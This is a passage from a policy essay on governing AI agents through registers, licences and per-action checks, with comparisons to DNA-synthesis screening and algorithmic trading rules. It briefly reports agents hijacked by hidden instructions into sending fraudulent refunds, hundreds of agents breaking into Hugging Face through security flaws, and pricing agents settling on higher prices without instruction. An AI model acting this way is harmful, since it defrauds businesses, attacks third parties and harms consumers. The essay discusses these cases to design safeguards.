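Reliability is a bigger problem. If the register goes offline, banks must either refuse every agent or let every agent through. A mistaken revocation could also do a lot of damage, depending on what the authorities revoke. If they revoke a provider's registration, they stop the agents of all its customers, including those that have done nothing wrong. If they revoke the registration of one running copy, the provider can start another, so revocation works only if the new copy can't easily register.

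Regulators would also have to decide how long a revocation lasts. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Economic theory doesn't give a clear answer. Records help people avoid bad trading partners, but long records can also steer everyone towards a few agents with good histories, and erasing some records may help. Agents might also falsify their records. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, falsification always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, but medium-lived players can sometimes keep cooperating.

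### Recognising an agent

The off-switch works only if the bank knows it is dealing with an agent. Unlike an employer, which always knows when it is hiring someone, a bank may not know that software has logged in with the owner's password. NIST warned about this problem.

Lawmakers could penalise a bank for every unregistered agent it serves, whether or not it could have known. Cautious banks would then ask all their customers to prove they were human. Arbel and colleagues, who propose a similar duty, expect no new identification burden on people acting for themselves, but that would be true only if banks had another way to tell people from agents. If lawmakers instead penalised only banks that knew they were serving an unregistered agent, a bank would be safer if it didn't look too closely, as Arbel and colleagues recognise. A compromise would require agents to declare themselves and oblige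 banks to follow up obvious signs of automation. This would catch careless principals and some dishonest ones.

The duty also can't sensibly fall on everyone. A café owner who pays an $80 invoice over the phone won't check a federal database first, and few legislators would want to fine the café for failing to check. In practice the duty would fall on gatekeepers such as banks, large platforms and phone carriers. Registration is an identity rule, but an agent would have to be shut off where its actions take effect.

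Some counterparties, such as the buyers of illegal goods and money launderers that Arbel and colleagues mention, want anonymity on both sides of the transaction. Some victims never agree to a transaction. Hugging Face, for example, didn't choose to deal with the OpenAI agents that attacked it. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. The agents broke in through security flaws, so a rule about whom Hugging Face may do business with would not have stopped them.

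Even honest firms might struggle to comply, because they don't know which agents they have. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, agents are now in use without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. If an employee of the wholesaler connects a free AI agent to the company's email, it might not occur to anyone to register it.

### Companies that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose that an agent act through an A-corp, a registered company that humans own and AIs run. The register would list each company's owners and the public keys that its AIs use to sign. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The register could also list limits on each key, such as signing contracts only up to $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A counterparty could then check the agent's authority as well as its identity, whereas with a human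 employee it often has to guess what the employer has privately allowed.

Any act signed with the company's key would count as the company's act. If the wholesaler's A-corp gave a sub-agent a key and the sub-agent ordered the wrong goods, the A-corp couldn't escape the contract by arguing that the sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't treat the sub-agent as a separate party.

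Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually become compulsory. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to act through an A-corp and present its credentials, and businesses and platforms that deal with agents would have to verify those credentials. A business that failed to do so might share liability for any resulting harm, and anyone who presented a false credential could face criminal penalties. They also suggest a lighter version that would cover only risky fields, including finance, healthcare and driving.

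As with pairwise identifiers, the counterparty normally wouldn't learn the owner's name without a legal order. But this anonymity is hard to reconcile with the rule that A-corps must disclose their owners and publicly record any change. If the register is public, the counterparty can look up the owner there.

The most debatable feature is limited liability. Arbel and colleagues would protect the owner's personal assets from the A-corp's debts, partly to encourage people to use the system. Suppose the wholesaler puts $5,000 into an A-corp, and its agent wrongly cancels a restaurant's order and causes $50,000 in losses. The restaurant would recover only $5,000 unless a court made the wholesaler pay the rest. Courts can already do this in some cases, such as when an owner has left a company with too little money. Arbel and colleagues add that if the owner couldn't have prevented the harm, making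 the owner pay would deter nothing. That may be right, but the restaurant would still be short $45,000. Arbel and colleagues are willing to expand owners' liability, or even make it unlimited, if experience shows a need.

Shruti Rajagopalan raises a deeper objection to legal personhood for AI in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has treated many nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years it has done so through human officeholders whom courts could locate, question, prosecute and replace. A company's director, for example, can go to prison. An A-corp has human owners, but AIs do the jobs for which the law normally holds a human responsible. Arbel and colleagues would reply that the AIs will take care because they want to keep the company's money. Rajagopalan's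 history is a good reason not to rely on that incentive alone.

### Three tiers of registration

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three tiers, the highest of which addresses the restaurant's missing money. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier so that the legal system can identify it. Standard registration records a set of defined attributes and offers legal protections in return, including limited liability as an incentive to register. Courts can set the protection aside if someone abuses it. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the agent causes a loss. The registrant must also accept a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

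With a $50,000 bond, the restaurant could recover everything without suing the wholesaler personally. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price that bond. An agent with a history of wrong charges would presumably cost more to insure. Blycha and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that if the law holds deployers strictly liable for their agents but gives them no practical way to manage or insure the risk, many will avoid using agents.

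Werbach thinks this cycle of registration and insurance could sustain itself without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger when principals are dishonest. The wholesaler might well register to protect its assets, but a scammer whom nobody can find has little use for limited liability. Voluntary registration also does little for strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who had no chance to insist on a registered agent.

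The two proposals also differ on technology. Werbach would build the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Arbel and colleagues consider this unnecessary and possibly harmful, since blockchains became popular largely as a way to avoid governments and stay anonymous. They would have the state or a designated authority run an ordinary database.

### Senator Warner's register

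A proposal for a register of agent providers is now before the US Congress. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, whose full title is the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the U.S. Senate record. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that month that it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press (2026) calls the June text the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents.

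The bill is mainly about access. Under the June draft, online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let users delegate their accounts to an agent through a dedicated interface. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents used that interface. The wholesaler's provider would need to register if the agent managed the firm's listings on a very large marketplace, but not if it only phoned customers. Anyone who runs an agent for their own use also counts as a provider, so the owner would have to register if they had built the agent at home.

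The draft doesn't list what a registration must disclose. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they comply. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't specify what the evaluation should test, whether the provider must wait for the result, or what happens if the result is bad.

Registered providers would take on duties that no contract could waive. Their agents would have to protect users' data, follow their directions and reasonable expectations, keep real-time records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. An agent would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to another company's AI, for example by handing over the wholesaler's marketplace account. Certification by an independent body would be optional, but it would create a presumption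 of compliance that the FTC could rebut with evidence.

A provider that broke these duties could lose its registration, but the draft is unclear about how many violations that would take. One clause lets the FTC deregister a provider if any of its agents "has violated" a duty. Another attributes violations to the provider when they form a pattern or practice. If the first clause governs, a single purchase that violated a duty could end a provider's access to every large platform. The FTC could also impose penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

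Commentators disagree about how binding the register would be. CyberScoop's headline, *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, suggests official approval. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) likewise promises a system that can quickly approve new services and curtail those that betray consumers' trust. According to the email company Paubox, however, the FTC can remove violators from the register but can't bar platforms from using them.

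The draft supports parts of both readings. A provider must register to use the interface, and using it without registering would break a federal rule. But although a platform "may" refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, the draft doesn't require it to refuse, or even to check. The draft therefore lacks the counterparty duty that Hadfield's off-switch depends on. This may matter less than it seems, because large platforms often have their own commercial reasons to keep outside agents away.

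A provider might also avoid the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that take control of a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent would need no registration under the draft, and the platform might not recognise it as an agent, so less honest providers could keep operating this way without registering.

The closest thing to an entry test would be the platforms' privacy and security standards for agents. Platforms would have to set these where a threat made them reasonably necessary, and file them with the FTC. A platform that turned an agent away would have to explain why and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could overturn an arbitrary refusal.

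The bill leaves open who pays when an authenticated agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The June draft would create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. Until the group reported, users could learn from the register whom to complain to, but not whether they were owed anything.

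### Registering products in the EU

The EU's AI Act instead registers products. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and most types of high-risk system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The registration duties do not apply yet.

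The entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, a short description of how it works, and whether it is still on sale. Most entries will be public, except in areas such as policing and migration. Before registering a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, usually without an outside examiner, and registration itself involves no testing. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and national authorities can restrict the system if the provider still doesn't register it.

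The wholesaler's agent would probably not appear in the database, because chasing unpaid business invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. That could change if its provider sold it to decide which individuals were creditworthy enough for a payment plan. Even then, the database would contain one entry for the product, which would lead an investigator to the provider but not to the principal.

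New York's disclosure rule for large frontier developers makes a useful comparison, because it comes closest to registration and nothing else.

| Scheme | Who registers | What they disclose | What anyone tests | What a lapse costs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp (Arbel and colleagues) | The company through which AIs act | Owners, public keys, limits of authority | No entry test | Exclusion from mainstream finance; shared liability for counterparties | Registration, eventually compulsory |
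| *Agents, Inc* (Werbach) | Anyone who wants the legal protections | An identifier, then further attributes | No entry test, but the top tier needs a bond | Loss of the protections | Voluntary registration |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Agent providers, including people who run their own agent | Left to the FTC | An evaluation with no set content; optional certification | Loss of guaranteed access; penalties counted per user | Registration with some features of a licence |
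| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Contact details, purpose, basic workings, market status | The provider's own assessment in most cases | Fines; possible restriction of the system | Registration attached to product rules |
| New York frontier developer filing | Large frontier developers | Names, addresses, main owners, contacts | Nothing | $1,000 a day | Registration |

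### What a licence would have to test

None of the schemes in the table is a full licence, because none requires an agent to pass an independent test before it starts work. Hadfield and Koh think something like occupational licensing may become necessary for agents in law, finance and critical infrastructure. Such agents might need special training, or might be restricted to approved platforms where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether some agents would be too dangerous to admit to markets at all.

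The hard part is designing the test. A drug company knows broadly which risks a regulator will ask about and how to run a clinical trial. Hadfield argues that AI has no comparable science, which is why governments have rarely specified technical tests. China is an exception. Its 2024 draft security standard for licensing AI models requires a model to answer a set share of questions from a bank "correctly". This kind of test can measure what a model writes, but it is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do with access to a bank account.

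Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the result it wants and license competing private firms to design the tests and requirements that achieve it. AI companies would choose among these firms. Because they might choose the most lenient, the firms would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieved the result. For collection agents, the government might set a maximum rate of wrong charges. An agent that makes 300 wrong charges on 2,000 invoices has an error rate of 15%, and a competent tester should be able to catch that before the agent phones anyone.

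The forty stolen refunds would be much harder to catch in advance. A tester could try some hidden instructions on the agent, but an attacker can keep writing new ones after the test. A provider can also update the model behind the agent, and Hadfield notes that outsiders often can't tell whether the model they evaluated is still the one in use. A licence granted in January is therefore weak evidence about an agent that the owner connects to a refund account in March.

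## Controls placed on the action itself

A check on the refund itself doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in a January test. Suppose the collection agent asks the bank to send $600 back to a restaurant. The bank compares the request with its rules, then allows the refund, delays it, refuses it or asks a person to confirm it. The bank also records what it did.

### Inside a check

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that works this way. The software first rewrites the agent's request in a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields become identical. It then computes a decision d = f(A, P, S) to permit the act, defer it to a human or deny it. Here A is the act, P is the current policy and S is the relevant state, such as how much the agent has already refunded today. The same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can rerun the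 check a year later. Fatmi contrasts this with ordinary access control, which determines who may act but not whether a particular act should go ahead.

If the answer is yes, the software signs an approval for that exact request, and the tool that performs the action rejects any request without one. The approval must be tied to one request so that it can't be used for another. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, describe a system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission, and the designers had to replace the two signatures with one that covered both.

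The effectiveness of a check depends heavily on what information it has about S. The agent wrongly charged 300 customers who had already paid, and a check based only on amounts would have passed every charge. A check that also used past payments could refuse a second charge for the same invoice, provided it used the bank's records and not the ledger that the agent misread. Bucci and colleagues also warn of "ghost execution", in which an agent still has permission to act after the purpose of that permission has ended. Once the customers have settled all 2,000 invoices, the agent has no reason to charge anyone, but its credential may be valid until Friday.

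Automatic checks can be fast. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool without an approval succeeded. The software doesn't check whether a request reflects what the owner wanted.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the check breaks down. Fatmi's software denied or deferred the action in all 200 simulated failures. Bucci and colleagues agree that refusal should be the default, but they allow exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing. Emergency access is one such exception, while most refunds can wait until the bank's computers recover.

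Fatmi's software runs inside the organisation that uses the agent, so the wholesaler could install it but also remove it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, recommends building human approval into the system where possible, because an agent may "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its instructions. A law could go further and require the bank to run the check, so that neither the wholesaler nor a hijacker could switch it off.

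### Six kinds of control

Here is how the main types might apply to the forty stolen refunds of $490.

| Control | Example | Effect on the forty refunds | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No refunds to accounts that have never paid the firm | All forty fail | A customer who has changed banks needs another way to get the money |
| Size limit | No refund above $500 without approval | All forty go through | Large refunds take longer |
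| Rate limit | Five refunds an hour | The theft takes eight hours | Queues on busy days |
| Waiting period | The first refund to a new account waits 24 hours | No money leaves until the next day | Some customers wait a day |
| Confirmation by a person | The owner approves every refund | Depends on whether the owner reads them | The owner's time |
| Reversal | The bank can take a refund back within 30 days | Depends on whether the money is still there | Recipients can't be sure the money is theirs |

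The ban does best here because it targets accounts that never paid an invoice, and the thief can't easily avoid using them. The size limit does worst, and lowering it wouldn't help much. With a limit of $400, the thief could send 51 refunds of $390 and get slightly more than before.

Rate limits and waiting periods give someone time to notice a theft. If the owner checks the account two hours into the theft, a limit of five payments an hour keeps the loss to about $4,900. If nobody checks until Monday, the rate limit doesn't help, and a 24-hour wait may not either. So a delay should come with an alert to someone who can cancel the payment.

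Confirmation has the opposite problem, because people get too many alerts. NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without reading applies here, and Bucci and colleagues add that a tired owner may grant the agent broad authority just to stop the interruptions. They conclude that checks should get stricter as the consequences get worse. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Very fast approvals, such as forty refunds in forty seconds, probably mean that the owner isn't reading the requests.

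Who confirms the action also matters. The owner would have approved the 300 wrong charges if the ledger showed them as unpaid. The customers knew they had paid and stood to lose the money, so they were much more likely to catch the mistake. With the stolen refunds, it was the owner who stood to lose money.

Reversal works well for the wrong charges because the wholesaler still has the money and a reason to return it, but the thief will have moved the $19,600 as quickly as possible. Once the money is gone, a right of reversal doesn't remove the loss, and the law must still assign it to either the bank or the wholesaler.

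### Which acts are consequential?

A legislator can't attach all six controls to everything an agent does. The agent reads the ledger thousands of times a week, and few people would want the law to regulate that. The usual tests for choosing which acts to control are whether the act can be undone, how much harm it could do, and whether the harm falls on someone who didn't choose to use the agent.

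It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. IMDA notes that an agent can easily move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it can't easily take back an email to an outsider. Signing a contract or making a sale changes only a few records, yet it can create obligations that are hard to escape.

IMDA's guidance includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to answer requests to its own IT department. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle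 the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

But a company's own scoring mostly reflects what mistakes would cost the company. The test of third-party harm matters here because it separates refunds from charges. A mistaken refund of $40 costs the wholesaler $40, and the wholesaler can decide how carefully to guard against that. A mistaken charge costs a café owner who never agreed to deal with an agent, and I expect most legislators to start with that kind of harm. When they measure the size of a harm, they should count totals as well as single acts, because the thief's $490 refunds look trivial one at a time.

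The legislator must then find someone to run the check. A suitable gatekeeper sees the act before it takes effect, can stop it, and has an office or assets that the state can reach. A bank fits this description well. The developer of a free agent program that people run on their own computers usually doesn't, because the developer never sees the payments. Gatekeepers may also be reluctant, since every refusal can cost them a sale.

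### The example of synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers have faced this conflict for nearly twenty years. A laboratory sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, but researchers also need them for vaccines and diagnostic tests. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that suppliers are usually responsible for detecting suspicious orders, refusing them and reporting them where appropriate, while governments investigate who was behind them. In most countries, enforcement relies mainly on export control law, which penalises a supplier only if regulators find that it shipped dangerous material abroad without a licence.

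Screening starts with the order itself, as software compares the requested sequence with databases of "sequences of concern". The supplier needs only basic information about the customer unless the software finds a match, in which case the supplier looks much more closely at who is ordering the sequence and why.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance from 2024. It finds that all four call for a check on every customer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, evidence that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. The second requirement is hard to apply in practice. Customers often write just "research purposes" when asked what they will do with the DNA. Checking that an email address belongs to a university can also mislead, because legitimate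 researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses.

Checking customers is also much more expensive than checking sequences. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite earlier estimates that checking the sequence in a flagged order costs £0.53 and checking the customer costs £73. In their own experiment, two experts and several AI models looked up the affiliations, publications and sanctions status of 41 customers. The best configuration, which used the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 90.2% of the time, against 89.0% for the experts. It cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a human's final decision on the order.

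When Acelas and colleagues published in July, they knew of no jurisdiction that explicitly required suppliers to screen customers. But on 5 November the White House issued a policy for laboratories with federal life sciences funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these laboratories will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines only from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

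According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will test the screening software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. A control on orders therefore still needs something like a register, but it lists a fairly small number of suppliers rather than all their customers.

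The policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory and so bypass the commercial supplier. New machines will have to refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is worried that many older machines are already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

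The larger gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. As NTI points out, a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and careful suppliers have to compete with those that skip it. This may explain why some gatekeepers want a stricter law. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

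Two bills before Congress would help close the gap, but neither had passed when NTI wrote on 12 November. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the rules would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests. Fines could reach $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The EU is at an earlier stage. Its health ministers held a first debate on the proposed Biotech Act in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*.

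### The case for regulating the act

The main advantage of an action rule is that nobody has to recognise an agent. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with its database whether the order came from a chemist, a script or an agent that logged in with the chemist's password. A bank can hold the first refund to a new account without knowing what sent the request. Several of the hardest problems with registers therefore matter much less, because unregistered agents and agents that pass for their users are still subject to these controls.

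The ban on refunds to unknown accounts also applies to people, so it would stop a clerk at the wholesaler who was bribed to send the forty refunds. A law that applied only to registered agents would not cover the clerk, and it would give a dishonest principal a reason to pass the agent off as a human clerk.

The bank can apply one hourly limit to the wholesaler's account, however many copies of the collection agent share it, so no one has to decide whether twenty copies are one agent or twenty. The limit also stays in place when the provider replaces the underlying model.

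These advantages are greatest when the gatekeeper can see from the act itself that something is wrong, as with a late-night call or a second charge for a paid invoice.

### Where it falls short

Some harmful actions don't pass through an intermediary that could block them. No bank or phone carrier could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that runs an open model on its principal's own computer can write a thousand defamatory letters before anyone else sees one. The mail service could limit how many letters the agent sends, but it would have to read them to identify the defamation.

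Strict checks can also push activity elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues worry that if banks restrict agents too tightly, the agents will turn to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and oversight is limited. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly asks for one. That might work for mainstream products, but it again relies on the developer and does little about a principal who asks for such a transaction.

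Other harms, like the forty refunds, consist of many acts that each look innocent. IMDA describes rival companies' pricing agents watching one another and settling on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. Each price is lawful on its own, so there is no single price change to refuse. A gatekeeper can sometimes catch a pattern by keeping running totals, but only of the acts it sees. The Senate's DNA bill tries to address this by requiring suppliers to support a way of detecting split orders without exposing customers' private data. Patterns are even harder to catch when the acts are split across several identities.

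The lawfulness of some acts depends on who performs them. A doctor may write a prescription, but a patient may not write an identical one. An order for a sequence from a dangerous virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory and alarming from someone with no connection to biology. A gatekeeper that doesn't consider identity has to either block these acts for everyone or allow them for everyone.

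Gatekeepers may also reveal too much about their rules. If a gatekeeper publishes a $500 limit, a thief can send $490. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies that leave a bad actor unsure which supplier might let an order through. Such secrecy is harder to defend for ordinary payments, because honest customers need to know why their money is late.

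### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents attempt 1,000,000 acts, 0.1% of which are harmful, and the check catches 99% of the harmful acts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

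Only 990 of the 10,980 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The check misses just ten harmful acts, but harmless acts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the bank refused every flagged refund, it would turn away about ten honest requests for each theft it stopped.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than improving the catch rate, which barely helps. Even if the check caught all 1,000 harmful acts, only about 9% of flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless acts instead of 1%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about half the flags would be correct.

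The other way to raise the share of alarms that are true is to run the check where harm is more common. If 1% of the acts were harmful, the original check would produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Refunds to accounts that have never paid the firm are probably riskier than refunds in general, so a bank that checks only those will waste less time on false alarms, but thefts outside that group will go unchecked.

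Reviewing flags also costs money. If each review cost as much as the manual DNA customer checks in Acelas and colleagues' experiment, the 10,980 flags would cost about $154,000, or $156 for each harmful act caught. That might be worth paying to stop a theft of $490, but not a wrong charge of $40. At the AI-assisted price, the total falls to about $13,000, or $13 per harmful act caught. Neither figure includes the trouble caused to the 9,990 people who did nothing wrong. A supplier should tolerate a much higher rate of false alarms for DNA orders that could start an epidemic than a bank would for refunds.

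So a flag should usually lead to something milder than refusal. The bank might hold the refund for an hour, ask the owner to confirm it, or ask the agent for more information about itself.

### When the act triggers a demand for ID

Asking for more information combines the two approaches. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to showing ID, which people have to do to open a bank account but not to buy a sandwich with cash. They propose that agents should likewise face stricter demands for riskier acts, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. DNA suppliers already do a version of this by asking questions about the customer when a sequence is flagged.

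For the wholesaler, the bank might send an $80 refund to the account that made the original payment without asking anything about the agent. A $600 refund might require a credential showing the agent's authority. For a first refund to an unfamiliar account, the bank might require the principal's name and a confirmation from the owner's phone. The agent would reveal very little about itself in most transactions, and the bank would spend money on identity checks only where they were likely to matter.

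This also shortens the delays caused by false alarms. An honest agent that can prove its authority might clear a flag in seconds, while the owner might take until the evening to answer a message. But the hijacked agent could clear its flags just as quickly, since its credential is genuine, so the bank should still ask the owner about a refund to an unfamiliar account.

The agent can only show a credential that someone has already issued. A wholesaler that sends only small refunds could leave its agent unregistered for months without noticing. When it owes a customer $3,000, the bank will ask for proof of the agent's authority, and the customer will have to wait while the wholesaler gets it.

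## Automated trading: registered traders and order checks

For decades, financial markets have applied both identity rules and checks on each act to software that trades without a person approving each order. In the United States, orders normally reach an exchange through a broker. The broker must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, and usually must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers.

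Suppose the kitchen wholesaler puts $50,000 in a brokerage account and lets an AI agent trade with it. Neither the owner nor the agent needs a licence. The American identity rules apply to the broker and to some of the people who work there.

### Who has to pass the exam

Before 2016, a trader who helped design a trading algorithm at a brokerage had to register with FINRA, but the programmer who built it might not have had to. FINRA had seen algorithms produce manipulative trades and send orders without checking their accuracy. It worried that some developers could claim they didn't need to know their firm's legal duties (Federal Register, 2016).

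The SEC (2016) approved FINRA's remedy that April. It covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and anyone who supervises that work day to day. These people must pass the same exam as securities traders and take continuing education. FINRA calls this registration, but it is closer to a licence because it requires an exam.

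FINRA kept the requirement narrow. Junior programmers and the technicians who install a finished algorithm on the firm's computers don't have to register. If a firm buys an algorithm off the shelf, the outside developers are exempt, but the person who monitors it at the firm must register, and the firm is responsible for what the algorithm does. The rule covers a program that suggests trades only if it can also place orders itself. One trade association wanted FINRA to include partly automated systems, since they can cause the same problems, but FINRA preferred to start with systems that trade without material human intervention.

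The exam tests what a person knows about securities law, which may help them notice that a design is illegal, but it doesn't test the algorithm itself. The developer of the wholesaler's agent doesn't have to take the exam because they don't work for a broker.

### Labels for algorithms

The EU and India also identify the algorithm. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator. Its order records must identify the algorithm or person that decided on each trade and the one that carried it out. Each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms and must use them consistently. A regulator can therefore identify which of a bank's algorithms sent a burst of orders, but two banks that run the same software will label it differently.

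India's system is aimed at small investors. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, requires an identifier from the exchange on every algorithmic order that arrives through a broker's software connection. Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and again whenever they change it. If an algorithm causes problems, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders with its identifier without stopping other algorithms. This is close to the off-switch Hadfield wants for agents, but the exchange operates it directly instead of relying on thousands of counterparties to check a register.

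Investors who write their own algorithms must register only those that send more than ten orders a second to one exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors. Slower algorithms carry a standard tag, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE). These investors must also send their orders from a fixed internet address that their broker has approved. The broker FYERS tells customers in *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading* that it will reject orders from any other address. The exchange tightened the address rules again in November, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026).

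Brokers and software vendors found these requirements hard to implement. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but SEBI (2025) extended the deadline to April 2026 for brokers that weren't ready.

AI agents would fit awkwardly into this system. SEBI has a separate category for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate, and an agent built on a language model seems to belong there. Its provider would have to register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the agent, and register the agent again whenever its logic changed. If updating the underlying model counts as a change of logic, a provider that updates it monthly would have to register the agent twelve times a year. Providers must also run their strategies on the broker's servers, which is difficult if the model runs only in its developer's data centre.

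### Tracing orders to customers

The United States has no equivalent label for every algorithm, but its regulators can trace orders to customers. The SEC and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction of the May 2010 market crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when an order arrives, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it.

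The design that the SEC accepted in 2020 links these reports to a customer through the customer's tax number. Brokers convert the number into a code, which the system uses to create an identifier that is the same at every broker. If the wholesaler had accounts at three brokers, a regulator could put its orders from all three in sequence. Pairwise identifiers, which differ from one counterparty to the next, would prevent the brokers from doing this themselves.

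The audit trail's store of personal data is controversial. The trail can't block an order, because brokers report their trades afterward. It helps investigators but doesn't protect anyone on the day of the trade.

### One order, several checks

The checks that can stop an order come mainly from the market access rule (rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), when some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

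The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't specify these limits, so each broker sets its own. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, although it can let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the legal checks. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

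Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants to buy 400 shares at $50 each. It has already committed $25,000 of the $50,000, and the broker has set the limits below.

| Check | Broker's limit | 400 shares at $50 | 4,000 shares at $50, by mistake | The 400-share order, sent ten times in a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
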